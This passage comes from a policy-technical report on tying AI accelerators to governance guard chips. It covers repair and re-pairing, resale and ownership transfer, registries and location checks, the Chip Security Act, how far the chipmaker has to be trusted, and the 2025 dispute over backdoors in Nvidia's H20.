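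Allowing even a few re-pairings almost eliminates this loss. If guards fail independently at that rate, about 57 of the 100,000 accelerators would need a second replacement guard within five years, and probably no more than one would need a third. Real failures are less evenly spread. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. A limit of five or ten re-pairings would allow for such problem machines, failed flash memory and later changes of owner. It would also limit how often someone with a stolen signing key could move an accelerator.

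Data centers that can't wait for the authority or won't connect to it could keep spare guards with tokens signed in advance. If each group of 100 accelerators has two spares, the authority signs 200 tokens per group, one for each possible pairing of accelerator and spare, or 200,000 for the whole cluster. If the operator restocks every three months, the chance that a group runs out of spares in that time is less than one in a thousand. This approach weakens the binding, because someone who extracts a spare's keys could use its tokens to run all 100 accelerators in the group. Smaller groups limit this damage but require more spares.

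The operator could also replace the accelerator, guard and enclosure as one sealed unit. The new unit would arrive already paired, so nobody in the data center would need a token. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can reopen, but if the guard failed, the operator would then have to discard a working accelerator, as with permanent fuses.

| Policy | What happens when a guard dies | Main weakness |
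|---|---|---|
| Permanent fuses | The operator scraps the accelerator | Wastes working accelerators |
| Limited re-pairings | The authority signs a token for a new guard | Repairs wait for the authority |
| Spare guards approved in advance | A technician installs a spare and its token | One spare's keys could unlock a whole group |
| Whole sealed units | A technician replaces the unit | Wastes working accelerators unless the factory can recover them |

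For most data centers, allowing a limited number of re-pairings looks best. Pre-approved spares make sense mainly at isolated sites, where inspectors could count them at each visit.

The guard's location also affects how hard it is to replace. Petrie and Aarne describe a plug-in security module that operators can replace without changing the motherboard. But the module is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily falsify the data a guard there receives.

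### Can operators swap sealed units as they swap accelerators today?

Petrie and colleagues claim in the interim report that if each enclosure held one accelerator, operators could swap faulty accelerators just as they do now. This is plausible for the H100. In Dell's instructions, the technician releases four corner screws and lifts out one GPU with its heatsink. A sealed unit of about the same shape could come out the same way, provided the enclosure also had room for a guard and let the heat escape.

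Some B200 servers have a similar design. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* describes unscrewing the GPUs one at a time and then replacing the board beneath them. Sealed units could move to the new board with their pairings intact. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex* explains how the technician can instead lift out the whole assembly and ship it back for repair. A guard mounted on the shared board would be shipped with the assembly.

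The interim report's claim fits Nvidia's GB200 systems less well. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 Hardware Architecture and Component*, the main board of the NVL72 rack carries two GPUs and a CPU. Lenovo's *Remove GB200-NVL4 board*, which covers a related product, instructs the technician to lift out the entire board. An enclosure around such a board would contain more than one accelerator, which the claim excludes. Petrie and colleagues themselves warn that maintaining a multi-GPU enclosure securely could be very complicated.

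Larger sealed units could include spare accelerators, which Petrie and Aarne compare to the spare memory in solid-state drives. To have a 95 percent chance of keeping 72 accelerators working for five years, a unit would need about 6 spares at the failure rate of Delta's H100s, or about 18 at a failure rate of 3 percent per year. The network must also be able to route around a failed accelerator. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in an NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in the grids that link Google's TPUs.

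Even when the physical swap is quick, the other guards in the cluster need the new unit's public key before they can send it data. The authority also has to retire the old unit.

### Apple's experience with paired parts

Apple's iPhones show what can go wrong when a manufacturer ties parts together. Independent shops could replace an iPhone's fingerprint sensor but could not pair the new one with the phone's security processor. Many repaired phones worked for months without the fingerprint function, then showed "Error 53" and would not start after their owners updated the software.

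After widespread complaints in February 2016, Apple apologized, said the check was meant as a factory test, and released software that made the phones work again. The fingerprint sensor stayed off in phones with unauthorized replacements. In 2018 an Australian court fined Apple A$9 million for telling at least 275 customers that they had lost their right to a remedy because of an outside repair.

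The revived phones kept working without the sensor. A paired accelerator would have to stop computing, but it could still run diagnostics and report why it had stopped, which would spare technicians from replacing the wrong part. The chipmaker should also enforce pairing from the first day, because a later update that began enforcing it could shut down many previously repaired servers at once.

Apple has since made authorized repairs easier. In 2022 it began selling parts and tools to US customers, who had to contact Apple after some repairs to configure the new part. In 2024 it moved this step onto the phone and began supporting used Apple parts in newer models. It also extended its theft lock to parts, so a phone restricts calibration of a part from a locked or lost phone. The authority's register of retired chips would serve a similar purpose.

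Some of the iPhone's configuration is calibration, such as adjusting a display's colors, and has little to do with security. A new guard might also need its high-speed link adjusted. Any technician should be able to do this without a token, since an authority that controlled calibration could block repairs for no security benefit.

Repairers argue that parts pairing lets a manufacturer control who can fix a product and at what price, and that it turns working parts into waste. Several US states have largely accepted this argument. Oregon's 2024 law bars manufacturers from using parts pairing to block or degrade a working replacement part in consumer electronics made after January 1, 2025. Washington's restrictions on consumer products took effect in January 2026, as did Colorado's, which cover digital equipment more broadly. As passed in 2024, Colorado's law had no general exemption for servers,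 so a company selling paired accelerators there might need an exemption.

Apple opposed Oregon's restriction, arguing that it would force manufacturers to accept parts of unknown origin and so put customers' security and privacy at risk. The security argument is stronger for a governed accelerator, because its owner may want a replacement guard that fails to enforce the rules, and letting the owner approve any part would defeat the purpose of pairing.

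The repairers' concern about monopoly still applies, especially if the company that sells replacement guards also decides which ones the accelerator may accept. The authority could reduce this concern by approving any certified guard, whoever sold it, and by letting any qualified technician install it. It could also commit to answering repair requests within a day, which would add little to some existing repair times. In one case on Delta, a server that needed only a reset was out of service for 19 hours after a memory error.

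## What happens when paired hardware is resold, moved or scrapped?

Operators eventually replace their accelerators with faster ones and can sell the old ones, many of which still work. A sale can transfer thousands of working accelerators to a company that the governance key authority has never dealt with, whereas in a repair the authority already knows the operator and the building.

### Owner, guard and authority

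A sale can change up to three things about a governed accelerator: its owner, its pairing record and its authority. The owner decides what work the accelerator does and whose data it holds. The pairing record determines which guard it accepts. The authority is the body whose signed approvals it accepts.

When a data center sells a whole server, only the owner has to change. If a recycler takes the server apart and sells the accelerators and guards to different customers, the pairings change too. If a cloud company moves its own racks abroad, the owner and the pairings stay the same, but a different authority may take over.

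| Key or record | Pair sold together | Parts sold separately | Pair moved across a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root keys and manufacturer identity keys | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Owner's keys, data and model weights | Erase the seller's and load the buyer's | Erase the seller's and load the buyers' | Keep |
| Link keys | Erase at power-off and renew at the next start | Erase at power-off and renew with the new partner | Erase at power-off and renew at the next start |
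| Pairing records and counters | Keep | Erase the records, raise the counters and pair again | Keep |
| Guard's total of past computing | Keep | Send a signed final total to the authority | Keep |
| Authority's public key | Keep | Keep | Keep, or replace if another authority takes over |
| Operating license, if the guard needs one | Renew for the buyer | Renew for each new pair | Renew for the new location |

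A chip's identity keys have to stay the same through every sale because the authority uses them to identify the chip in its register. If a seller could make a chip generate a new key, a stolen accelerator could return as an unknown chip. The guard's total also has to carry over, because otherwise two companies could reset their totals by selling each other their servers.

Selling an intact pair requires no new pairing approval. The authority only has to record the buyer. If it objects to the buyer, it can refuse to renew the operating license, a signed permission that some guards would need to keep their accelerators running.

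### Changing owners in OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, has a detailed procedure for changing owners. In OpenTitan's current draft, a seller can transfer a chip to a named buyer without the manufacturer's help:

1. The seller signs an unlock command that contains the chip's identifier, its current nonce and the buyer's public key. The chip checks the signature, restarts, and from then on accepts a new configuration only from that buyer.
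2. The seller delivers the chip.
3. The buyer writes a signed configuration into the chip, including the keys that may sign its firmware. The chip still holds the seller's configuration.
4. The buyer loads signed firmware and restarts the chip. If the firmware is invalid, the chip goes back to the seller's settings and the buyer can try again.
5. Once the new firmware runs, the buyer signs an activation command with a fresh nonce. The chip replaces the seller's configuration with the buyer's and locks.

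A thief who intercepts the chip after step 1 can't take it over. A seller who doesn't have a buyer yet can unlock the chip for anyone, but then a thief could take it over too. In the draft, step 5 includes erasing the seller's firmware, but the option to do this is marked as unimplemented, so a careful seller would wipe any secrets before shipping.

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, which describes an earlier version of the procedure, makes that wipe the first step. The chip also generates a new owner secret during the transfer and derives the buyer's identity key from it. The manufacturer can approve a new owner for an unlocked chip but can't unlock one that still has an owner.

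This procedure doesn't fully fit the sale of a guard, because OpenTitan's owner decides which firmware the chip runs, and an operator with that power could install firmware that approved everything. On a guard built from OpenTitan, the authority would have to be the owner in OpenTitan's sense, and the company that bought the hardware would control only its own data and workload keys.

The five steps would then be useful for moving a guard from one authority to another. The first authority would name the second in step 1, so a smuggler couldn't substitute their own. The accelerator would also have to accept the new authority. The illustrative pairing protocol puts the authority's public key in permanent memory, so a chipmaker that wanted to allow handovers would need to keep the key in a replaceable record instead, protected by the fuse counter.

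OpenTitan has a setting that can limit the damage from a stolen unlock key by preventing that key from changing the owner. Changing the setting requires the more valuable owner key, which OpenTitan suggests storing offline and using only with several people's approval.

With Caliptra, the security block for larger chips, a buyer gets a new owner identity by adding random bits to the chip's fuses. Nobody can reset the fuses, and the chip has room for only 32 bytes of these bits, so repeated sales would be a problem. If the first owner uses all 32 bytes, the second can't add any. Four owners could each add 8 bytes, but a former owner who also had the root key could then work out the next owner's identity by guessing only 64 bits, which a large cluster of GPUs might manage.

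Adding new randomness would also invalidate a pairing record that named the old owner identity, so the buyer of an intact pair should leave these fuses unchanged. Chips sold separately need a new pairing anyway, and that is a better time to add randomness.

### Changing partners in payment terminals

The card payment industry already has messages for moving a device from one partner to another. A payment terminal encrypts customers' PINs with keys from a bank's or payment processor's host computer. TR-34, a specification from the US financial standards body X9, ties each terminal to one host at a time. The terminal and host both start with certificates from an authority they trust.

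| Operation | What the two devices exchange | What the terminal does |
|---|---|---|
| Bind | Their certificates, plus the host's list of revoked certificates | Stores the host's identity and accepts keys only from that host |
| Unbind | A random number from the terminal, then a release signed by the current host | Deletes the host's identity |
| Rebind | A random number from the terminal, then the new host's certificate in a message signed by the current host | Replaces the old host's identity with the new one |

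If the current host can't or won't cooperate, a higher authority can sign the unbind or rebind message instead.

For a governed accelerator, a rebind signed only by the current partner would be dangerous, because someone who stole a guard's keys could pair its accelerators with imitation guards. The authority's re-pairing token is closer to the message signed by a higher authority. But in a sale, unlike in most repairs, both chips still work, so the authority can require both to sign before it separates them.

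Suppose one buyer wants accelerator A and another wants its guard, G. The illustrative protocol could separate them as follows:

1. A and G each sign the authority's nonce together with their pairing records. G adds its final total of A's computing.
2. The authority signs a release that names both chips and the next counter value for each.
3. A checks the release, blows a fuse, erases its pairing record and switches off its computing circuits. It then sends the authority a signed receipt.
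4. G checks the release, raises its counter, deletes A's hash and erases the seller's keys.
5. After delivery, each buyer requests an ordinary pairing approval with the next counter value.

The authority should wait for A's receipt before approving a new partner for G. Otherwise two accelerators could accept the same guard. After step 3, A is as useless to a thief as a new accelerator that has never had a guard.

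### When the manufacturer refuses or no longer exists

Anyone whose signature is required for a sale can block it. Pritikin and colleagues discuss this problem for network equipment in the BRSKI standard (RFC 8995). Under BRSKI, a device that has been reset to its factory settings needs a new voucher from the manufacturer before it can join a buyer's network. The manufacturer can allow resales unless someone objects, or wait for the seller to report the sale. It can also refuse a voucher for stolen equipment, and the thief's request then reveals the thief's network to the manufacturer.

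But the manufacturer can also refuse to issue a voucher because it dislikes the sale, has stopped supporting the product or hasn't received an annual fee. A false report of theft could block an honest owner. Pritikin and colleagues consider vouchers a weak way to enforce license terms, because a device rarely needs one after it has joined a network. A guard that needed a new operating license every month would give the license issuer much more power over owners.

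An owner who gets a long-lived voucher in advance can use it to reset the device years later, even if the manufacturer has gone out of business. That voucher names the owner's network, so it doesn't help a later buyer. The manufacturer could also let owners add another organization's key to the list that the device trusts, and that organization could then approve resales.

If the authority governing a cluster shut down, the cluster would keep working for some time, because paired chips can start without the authority. Owners could keep running the accelerators and could sell them together with their guards, but they couldn't replace a broken guard or split a pair. If the guards needed operating licenses, the whole cluster would stop when the licenses expired.

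A chipmaker could store a successor's public key in each accelerator so that the successor could approve pairings if the authority closed. However, a thief would then have a second signing key to steal. If the chipmaker itself closed, the certificates already in the chips would still work, but nobody could sign security fixes for the accelerators' firmware.

### AMD's processor lock

The closest precedent in data centers is AMD's Platform Secure Boot, which can tie a server processor to one company's motherboards. AMD explains in ServeTheHome's 2020 article *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* that its processors leave the factory unlocked. The first time a processor starts on a board with the feature enabled, it blows fuses that bind it to the server maker's firmware-signing key. After that, it works only on boards that use the same key.

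This is class binding on first contact. The processor can move to another Dell server, for example, but not to a Supermicro one. ServeTheHome discovered the lock in 2018, when a processor it had tried in a Dell server stopped working in its other test machines. Some buyers of Lenovo workstations later found their processors were locked to Lenovo boards, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*.

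Dell says it uses the lock to help stop attackers from planting malware in a server's firmware. It acknowledges that the lock limits reuse but considers moving processors to other brands' servers a "rather limited use case" for old equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* adds that the lock makes stolen processors harder to use. HPE leaves its processors unlocked and protects its firmware with its own management chip. That alternative would not work for guard pairing, because the accelerator itself has to refuse to run without its paired guard.

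The lock causes trouble for the used market because recyclers often sell servers in parts. Large cloud companies' servers may not work in an ordinary data center, so a recycler removes the processors and memory. A locked processor looks the same as an unlocked one, so the buyer may not discover the lock until the processor fails to start. ServeTheHome expects more electronic waste as a result, while Dell points to its recycling services. These reports come from individual testers and buyers, so they are enough to establish that the problem exists but not to estimate how much resale value the lock destroys.

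The same problem would arise with accelerators, and mistakes would cost more because accelerators are more expensive. A buyer should be able to look up an accelerator's pairing status before paying, and the accelerator should report that status whenever it has power, even with its computing circuits off.

ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* proposes a permanent release for locked processors. A released processor would work on any board with Platform Secure Boot turned off, but could never use the feature again. An equivalent release for accelerators would let them run without a guard, which pairing is meant to prevent. A governed accelerator should instead return to the unpaired state, in which it can't compute.

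### Registries and disposal

The authority can notice that an accelerator is missing only if it knows who should have it. Aarne and Petrie recommend an international registry that records each guarded device's owner and, ideally, its location. Inspectors would use the registry to choose devices for random visits, check them for tampering, and confirm that the registered owner still had them. Governments would also know whom to hold responsible if a device was found to violate the rules.

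The registry would include powerful accelerators without guards, because someone could buy them legally one at a time and assemble a secret cluster. Aarne and Petrie think a system could do without a registry only if its enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, its guards could block every violation and unguarded accelerators posed no threat. They consider this very unlikely when governments first rely on guards.

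An owner could report a working pair as scrapped and keep using it, because the two chips don't check the registry when they start. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners dispose of failed devices verifiably, such as by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. For working pairs, the facility should first ask both chips to sign a challenge, so that the owner can't hand in decoys. The owner should erase its data and model weights before the pair leaves the building.

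Aarne and Petrie also propose that devices record when they are powered on and off. Owners would have to explain any period without power, which would make it harder to switch a device off secretly and tamper with it. A resold device might be off for weeks, and an inspector could compare that gap with the shipping records. The guard would need a trustworthy clock to measure the gap, perhaps powered by the same battery that preserves its keys.

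Cameras could watch installed clusters between inspections. Aarne and Petrie want a trusted party to install tamper-resistant cameras, positioned so that they reveal nothing about the computations. If a device turned up away from its registered location, the authority could refuse to renew its operating license.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A ping-based check can test whether an accelerator is near its registered location. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the accelerator a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the accelerator is no more than 1,500 kilometers from the landmark. An operator can delay a reply to make the accelerator seem farther away, but can't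 make it seem closer.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ways of checking where chips are and finds that a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible. The cost would be manageable but not trivial. The system would help investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

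CSET recommends that regulators first let companies choose their own methods, then consider a mandate after a test period. It also recommends that a certified third party run the ping servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Its most important recommendation for resale is that a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed owners several times.

The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported in May 2025 that the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chipmakers to equip advanced AI chips with "location verification". By November 2026, the draft allowed facility inspections, company attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

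The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of measures restricting chip sales to China, which committee members also want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Those measures may include the Chip Security Act.

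The Act as introduced would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. CSET's central body would need up-to-date locations, but could get them from ordinary paperwork. Neither that version of the Act nor CSET's main recommendations would require a particular device key or a signed record of each transfer.

Inspections and attestations can identify an accelerator by its serial number, but a ping needs a key in practice, because otherwise any cheap computer near the landmark could answer for the missing accelerator. Nvidia's accelerators already have suitable identity keys. However, if a smuggler extracted one, a computer at the approved site could use it to answer pings while the accelerator ran abroad.

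Nvidia's view of the Act is unclear. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

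Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. He earlier told Reuters he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting at all. Such a rule would resemble guard pairing more closely than location checks do, because the hardware itself would enforce it.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. NVIDIA presents it as a way to provide evidence for export audits, not as a way to lock GPUs, so a GPU resold to someone outside the program would presumably keep running.

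## How much must everyone trust the chipmaker?

Fleet Intelligence can verify a GPU's identity only because Nvidia gave the GPU a key and signed a certificate for it. A paired accelerator would also depend on its maker for its key and certificate, as well as for the circuit that keeps it off when the guard is missing. A separate guard lets another company decide how to measure and report what the accelerator does, but the chipmaker still controls everything inside the accelerator, including that circuit.

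### Powers the chipmaker keeps

A chipmaker might cheat, but an honest one could also lose control of its systems to hackers or receive an order from its own government, possibly with a ban on telling customers.

| Power | If the maker is dishonest | If hackers get in | If a government compels the maker | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying device identities | It certifies a decoy as a real accelerator | They sign certificates for fake devices | It revokes the certificates of a rival country's chips | Auditors who compare certificates with production counts; owners whose chips lose their certificates |
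| Signing accelerator firmware | It signs a version that skips the pairing check | They sign such a version themselves | It signs a version that slows, stops or spies on certain customers' chips | A guard that checks firmware fingerprints; probably nobody if the accelerator is stolen |
| Setting fuses | It leaves the test mode open or keeps copies of root keys | They change settings or copy keys on the test line | It adds a second authority key that can approve pairings | Inspectors at final test; a laboratory that reads the fuses of sampled chips |
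| Building the pairing lock | It adds a secret command that turns off the lock | They alter the design files | It builds in a hidden bypass or shutdown | Anyone who finds a chip running without a guard; probably nobody if a secret command controls it |

If guards check for revoked certificates, the maker could idle a rival's cluster by revoking its accelerators' certificates, because the guards would then refuse to work with those accelerators. The accelerators themselves could still start, since once paired they don't need to contact their maker. The owner would notice the idle cluster immediately but couldn't reverse the revocation.

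Bad firmware is easier to hide. A guard can compare the accelerator's firmware fingerprint with a list of approved versions, but a stolen accelerator has no guard to do this. An operator could also reinstall a genuine older version with a flaw in its pairing check. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which a chip accepts only firmware with a version number above one stored in secure memory. The chipmaker could avoid these problems by building the pairing check into the accelerator's circuits, but then it couldn't fix a mistake after manufacture.

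The lock is the hardest part to verify. Anyone can disconnect an accelerator from its guard and see whether it still computes. This test would reveal a missing lock, but not a secret command that turns the lock off. If the command contained a 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion values per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

### Comparing key tables

Guards that form a cluster without contacting an outside system need a local table of each other's public keys. The accelerator's manufacturer would typically supply this table. Nvidia already supports a similar arrangement for checking GPUs on isolated networks. A manufacturer that put an impostor's key in the table could get other guards to send the impostor their link keys, and the impostor could then read the cluster's traffic.

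Petrie and Aarne think a jointly maintained service would help when several countries are involved. They expect the easiest way to provide one is for each party monitoring production to publish its own table. Suppose the maker and observers from two rival blocs each publish one. The entries below are hashes of the devices' public keys, shortened to four characters.

| Device | Maker's table | Bloc X's table | Bloc Y's table |
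|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 7a1c | 7a1c | 7a1c |
| 1002 | e05b | e05b | e05b |
| 1003 | 91d4 | 91d4 | 3f68 |
| 1004 | c2b7 | c2b7 | c2b7 |

A simple program can find the mismatch at device 1003. With 16-byte device numbers and 32-byte hashes, a table of a million devices takes up only 48 megabytes.

A majority vote wouldn't settle which key is right, even though two tables list 91d4. Bloc Y's observers may have made an error, or the maker may have given Bloc X an impostor's key. An investigator should find the device and ask it to sign a fresh challenge. If the signature matches 3f68, the maker and Bloc X have listed the wrong key for the device, and someone else may hold the private key for 91d4. Other guards should send nothing to device 1003 until the investigator has an answer.

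The comparison is useful only if the observers read the keys from the chips with their own equipment. Tables copied from the maker's spreadsheet would match even if every entry were false. The maker could also publish a correct table and send a different one to a single data center. To prevent this, a guard should load a table only if the observers have signed its hash.

Comparing three honestly kept tables would still miss some attacks. If someone had copied device 1001's private key, the public key would still be 7a1c in every table, and the thief could sign as device 1001. The tables would also match if the chip had the right key but also a hidden bypass. A chip made while no observer was present wouldn't be in any of the tables.

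### Public logs of certificates

Web browsers faced a similar problem with certificate authorities. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google's websites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can add certificates to but nobody can change without being detected. Browsers such as Chrome now reject website certificates that are not in the logs. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

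A chipmaker could put device certificates in a log of the same kind. Suppose the log contains four certificates. Its operator hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, then combines the hashes in pairs:

h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and h12. A guard hashes certificate 3, combines the result with h4 and then with h12, and checks that it gets the published root. For a log of a million certificates, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, so even a simple guard could check it.

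If anyone changes or deletes an old certificate in the log, the log's root no longer matches. The log's operator could still show one version to the public and another to a single data center, so observers from rival blocs should compare and sign each root.

A log exposes false certificates only if someone recognizes them, and it does not prevent them. Google knew which certificates it had ordered, but an accelerator's owner may not know which ones the maker has signed. Certificates could instead be checked against the observers' tables. An identity certificate would be suspicious if no observer had seen the device, or if the device already had one. The log would also reveal roughly how many accelerators the maker produces, which the maker might want to keep secret.

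Logs can cover firmware too. Apple publishes a log of fingerprints of the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which process AI requests from its phones, and a phone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. If guards worked only with accelerators whose firmware was in a similar log, the chipmaker couldn't secretly give one customer a special version. But outsiders without the source code might not be able to tell what a logged version does.

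### Open designs and microscope images

An open guard design lets outsiders look for backdoors, but they may still miss one. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generated random numbers using two published constants. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. Outsiders couldn't tell from the constants whether anyone had that number.

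Aarne and Petrie therefore want rival countries to review a design together and demand a reason for every choice, or to design new components jointly. They expect existing open designs to work better for the guard's logic than for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because reviewers can use mathematical proofs to check logic. They are more skeptical of existing commercial security chips, because the makers rush to market and buyers usually can't judge how secure the chips are.

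The factory must then build the approved design. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking some of the guard factory's equipment so that making any other design requires an international representative's approval. Security researchers could also attack randomly chosen guard processors.

Inspectors would need microscope images to reveal altered circuits in the guards they sample. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, tested how well this works by comparing images of four chips with design files that differed from the chips in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometer process. A guard made with an older process would therefore be easier to check, but it might be too slow for the fastest links.

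Another option is to build the guard from an FPGA. Petrie and Aarne note that an FPGA's uniform structure might make tampering easier to spot. Its owner can also load different configurations that do the same job, so an attacker who altered the chip at the factory couldn't predict which circuits would handle the important data.

Imaging is much less useful for checking the accelerator. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, with far smaller features than the chips in the Bochum test, and Nvidia does not publish the design that inspectors would need for comparison. Inspectors could compare sampled H100s with each other, which might reveal a batch that differs from the rest but not a backdoor present in every chip.

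### What an open guard can't check

If different companies make the guard and the accelerator, the accelerator's maker can't rewrite the guard's rules or fake its signatures. The maker would have to get false information past a chip that another company designed to help a developer hide a training run, but it could still help a smuggler by weakening only its own chip.

While the two chips are connected, the guard can check a lot without trusting the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guard randomly repeat some of the accelerator's calculations. They would like it to be fast enough to check one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors, or groups of computing circuits, on a Blackwell GPU. If the guard could repeat a random 1 in 192 of the results, and the accelerator had falsified n of them, the chance of catching at least one would be:

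1 − (191/192)^n

This gives about 41 percent for 100 false results and 99.5 percent for 1,000. It would be hard for an accelerator from any manufacturer to disguise a large workload this way.

The guard can repeat a calculation only if it knows everything that affected the result. Petrie and Aarne warn that hidden data inside the accelerator would make this difficult. If the guard counts operations by reading the accelerator's own performance counters, the maker could build counters that undercount. Power measurements would be a rough check on the counters, since it is hard to do heavy computing without using a lot of electricity.

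According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors that handle tasks such as chip management and security. Some of them are used in the GPU System Processor, which has access to the entire GPU, including its memory controllers. A hidden function there could read a customer's model or stop the chip, and the guard could inspect only the data that crossed its link. Nvidia appears to have mathematically proved properties of the security logic on these small processors, but a rival government would still have to trust that Nvidia proved the right ones and shipped the same code.

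An open guard can therefore make cheating on a monitored workload much harder. It doesn't give outsiders a way to confirm that the accelerator will stay off without the guard, that nobody has copied the accelerator's identity key, or that the chipmaker can't shut the accelerator down.

### Guards from rival blocs

Countries that can't agree on one guard could use two. In Aarne and Petrie's design, two blocs of countries each design and make a guard chip to the same specification, and all the data passes through both chips. If the chips' outputs differ, the device locks. A backdoor in one guard would be useless unless the other guard had a matching one. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude.

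Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three guards from different manufacturers, in which any two can outvote the third. They warn that using several guards may also increase the risk that a single compromised one could sabotage the accelerator. The table shows how the choice of voting rule affects this risk, assuming that the circuit comparing the guards' outputs works and that no guard can cut the link on its own.

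| | One guard | Two guards that must agree | Three guards with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad guards needed to approve a forbidden workload | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad guards needed to stop a permitted workload | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A second guard also means more repairs, because guard failures in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would double to about 1,360 a year at the substitute failure rate. Aarne and Petrie think the extra hardware would be affordable if, for example, it raised the cost of the security measures from 5 percent to 10 percent of the device's cost.

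Whoever controls the comparing circuit can ignore a mismatch, so Aarne and Petrie would protect the circuit with an enclosure that both blocs trust, or with nested enclosures from different blocs. They leave the technical details of combining the guards for later work.

Pairing would need to change as well. If the accelerator's pairing record named only one guard, that guard could start it alone. The record should name both, and the accelerator should derive its link key from a secret shared with each:

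link key = KDF(secret shared with X's guard, secret shared with Y's guard, other inputs)

Neither guard could then compute the key without the other's contribution. But the accelerator would have to enforce this rule, so using guards from rival blocs wouldn't remove the need to trust the accelerator's maker.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc make the protective hardware for the other's accelerators. This could work for enclosures, because each bloc would want to build one that the other couldn't open. They reject it for guards, since a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

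### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025, a dispute began over what hidden powers Nvidia might have over the H20, a GPU it designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. That spring, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. In its July AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for exploring location checks on advanced chips.

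China's Ministry of State Security warned on July 21, 2025 that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors that let their makers control devices remotely. It recommended Chinese chips for sensitive work. Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes an English version of the regulator's notice. In it, the regulator cites US lawmakers' demands for tracking features and claims that American AI experts have said Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely are already mature.

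China's cyberspace regulator told Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and submit supporting documents. It said it wanted to protect Chinese users' data and network security, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The notice did not describe any test that had found a backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", CTV News reported. Its August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues more broadly that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and that governments have traditionally required companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia doesn't object to optional monitoring software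 that the customer controls.

Chinese officials remained wary after the denial. On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work.

Nvidia then developed the kind of optional software it had defended. In December, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that customers would be able to install an update that could indicate which country a GPU was in. It would use the GPU's existing confidential computing features, which protect data while the chip processes it. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The update shows that a chipmaker can add abilities to existing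 chips through software, so inspecting a chip once would not establish what it could do later. An optional location check isn't evidence of a backdoor in the H20, however.

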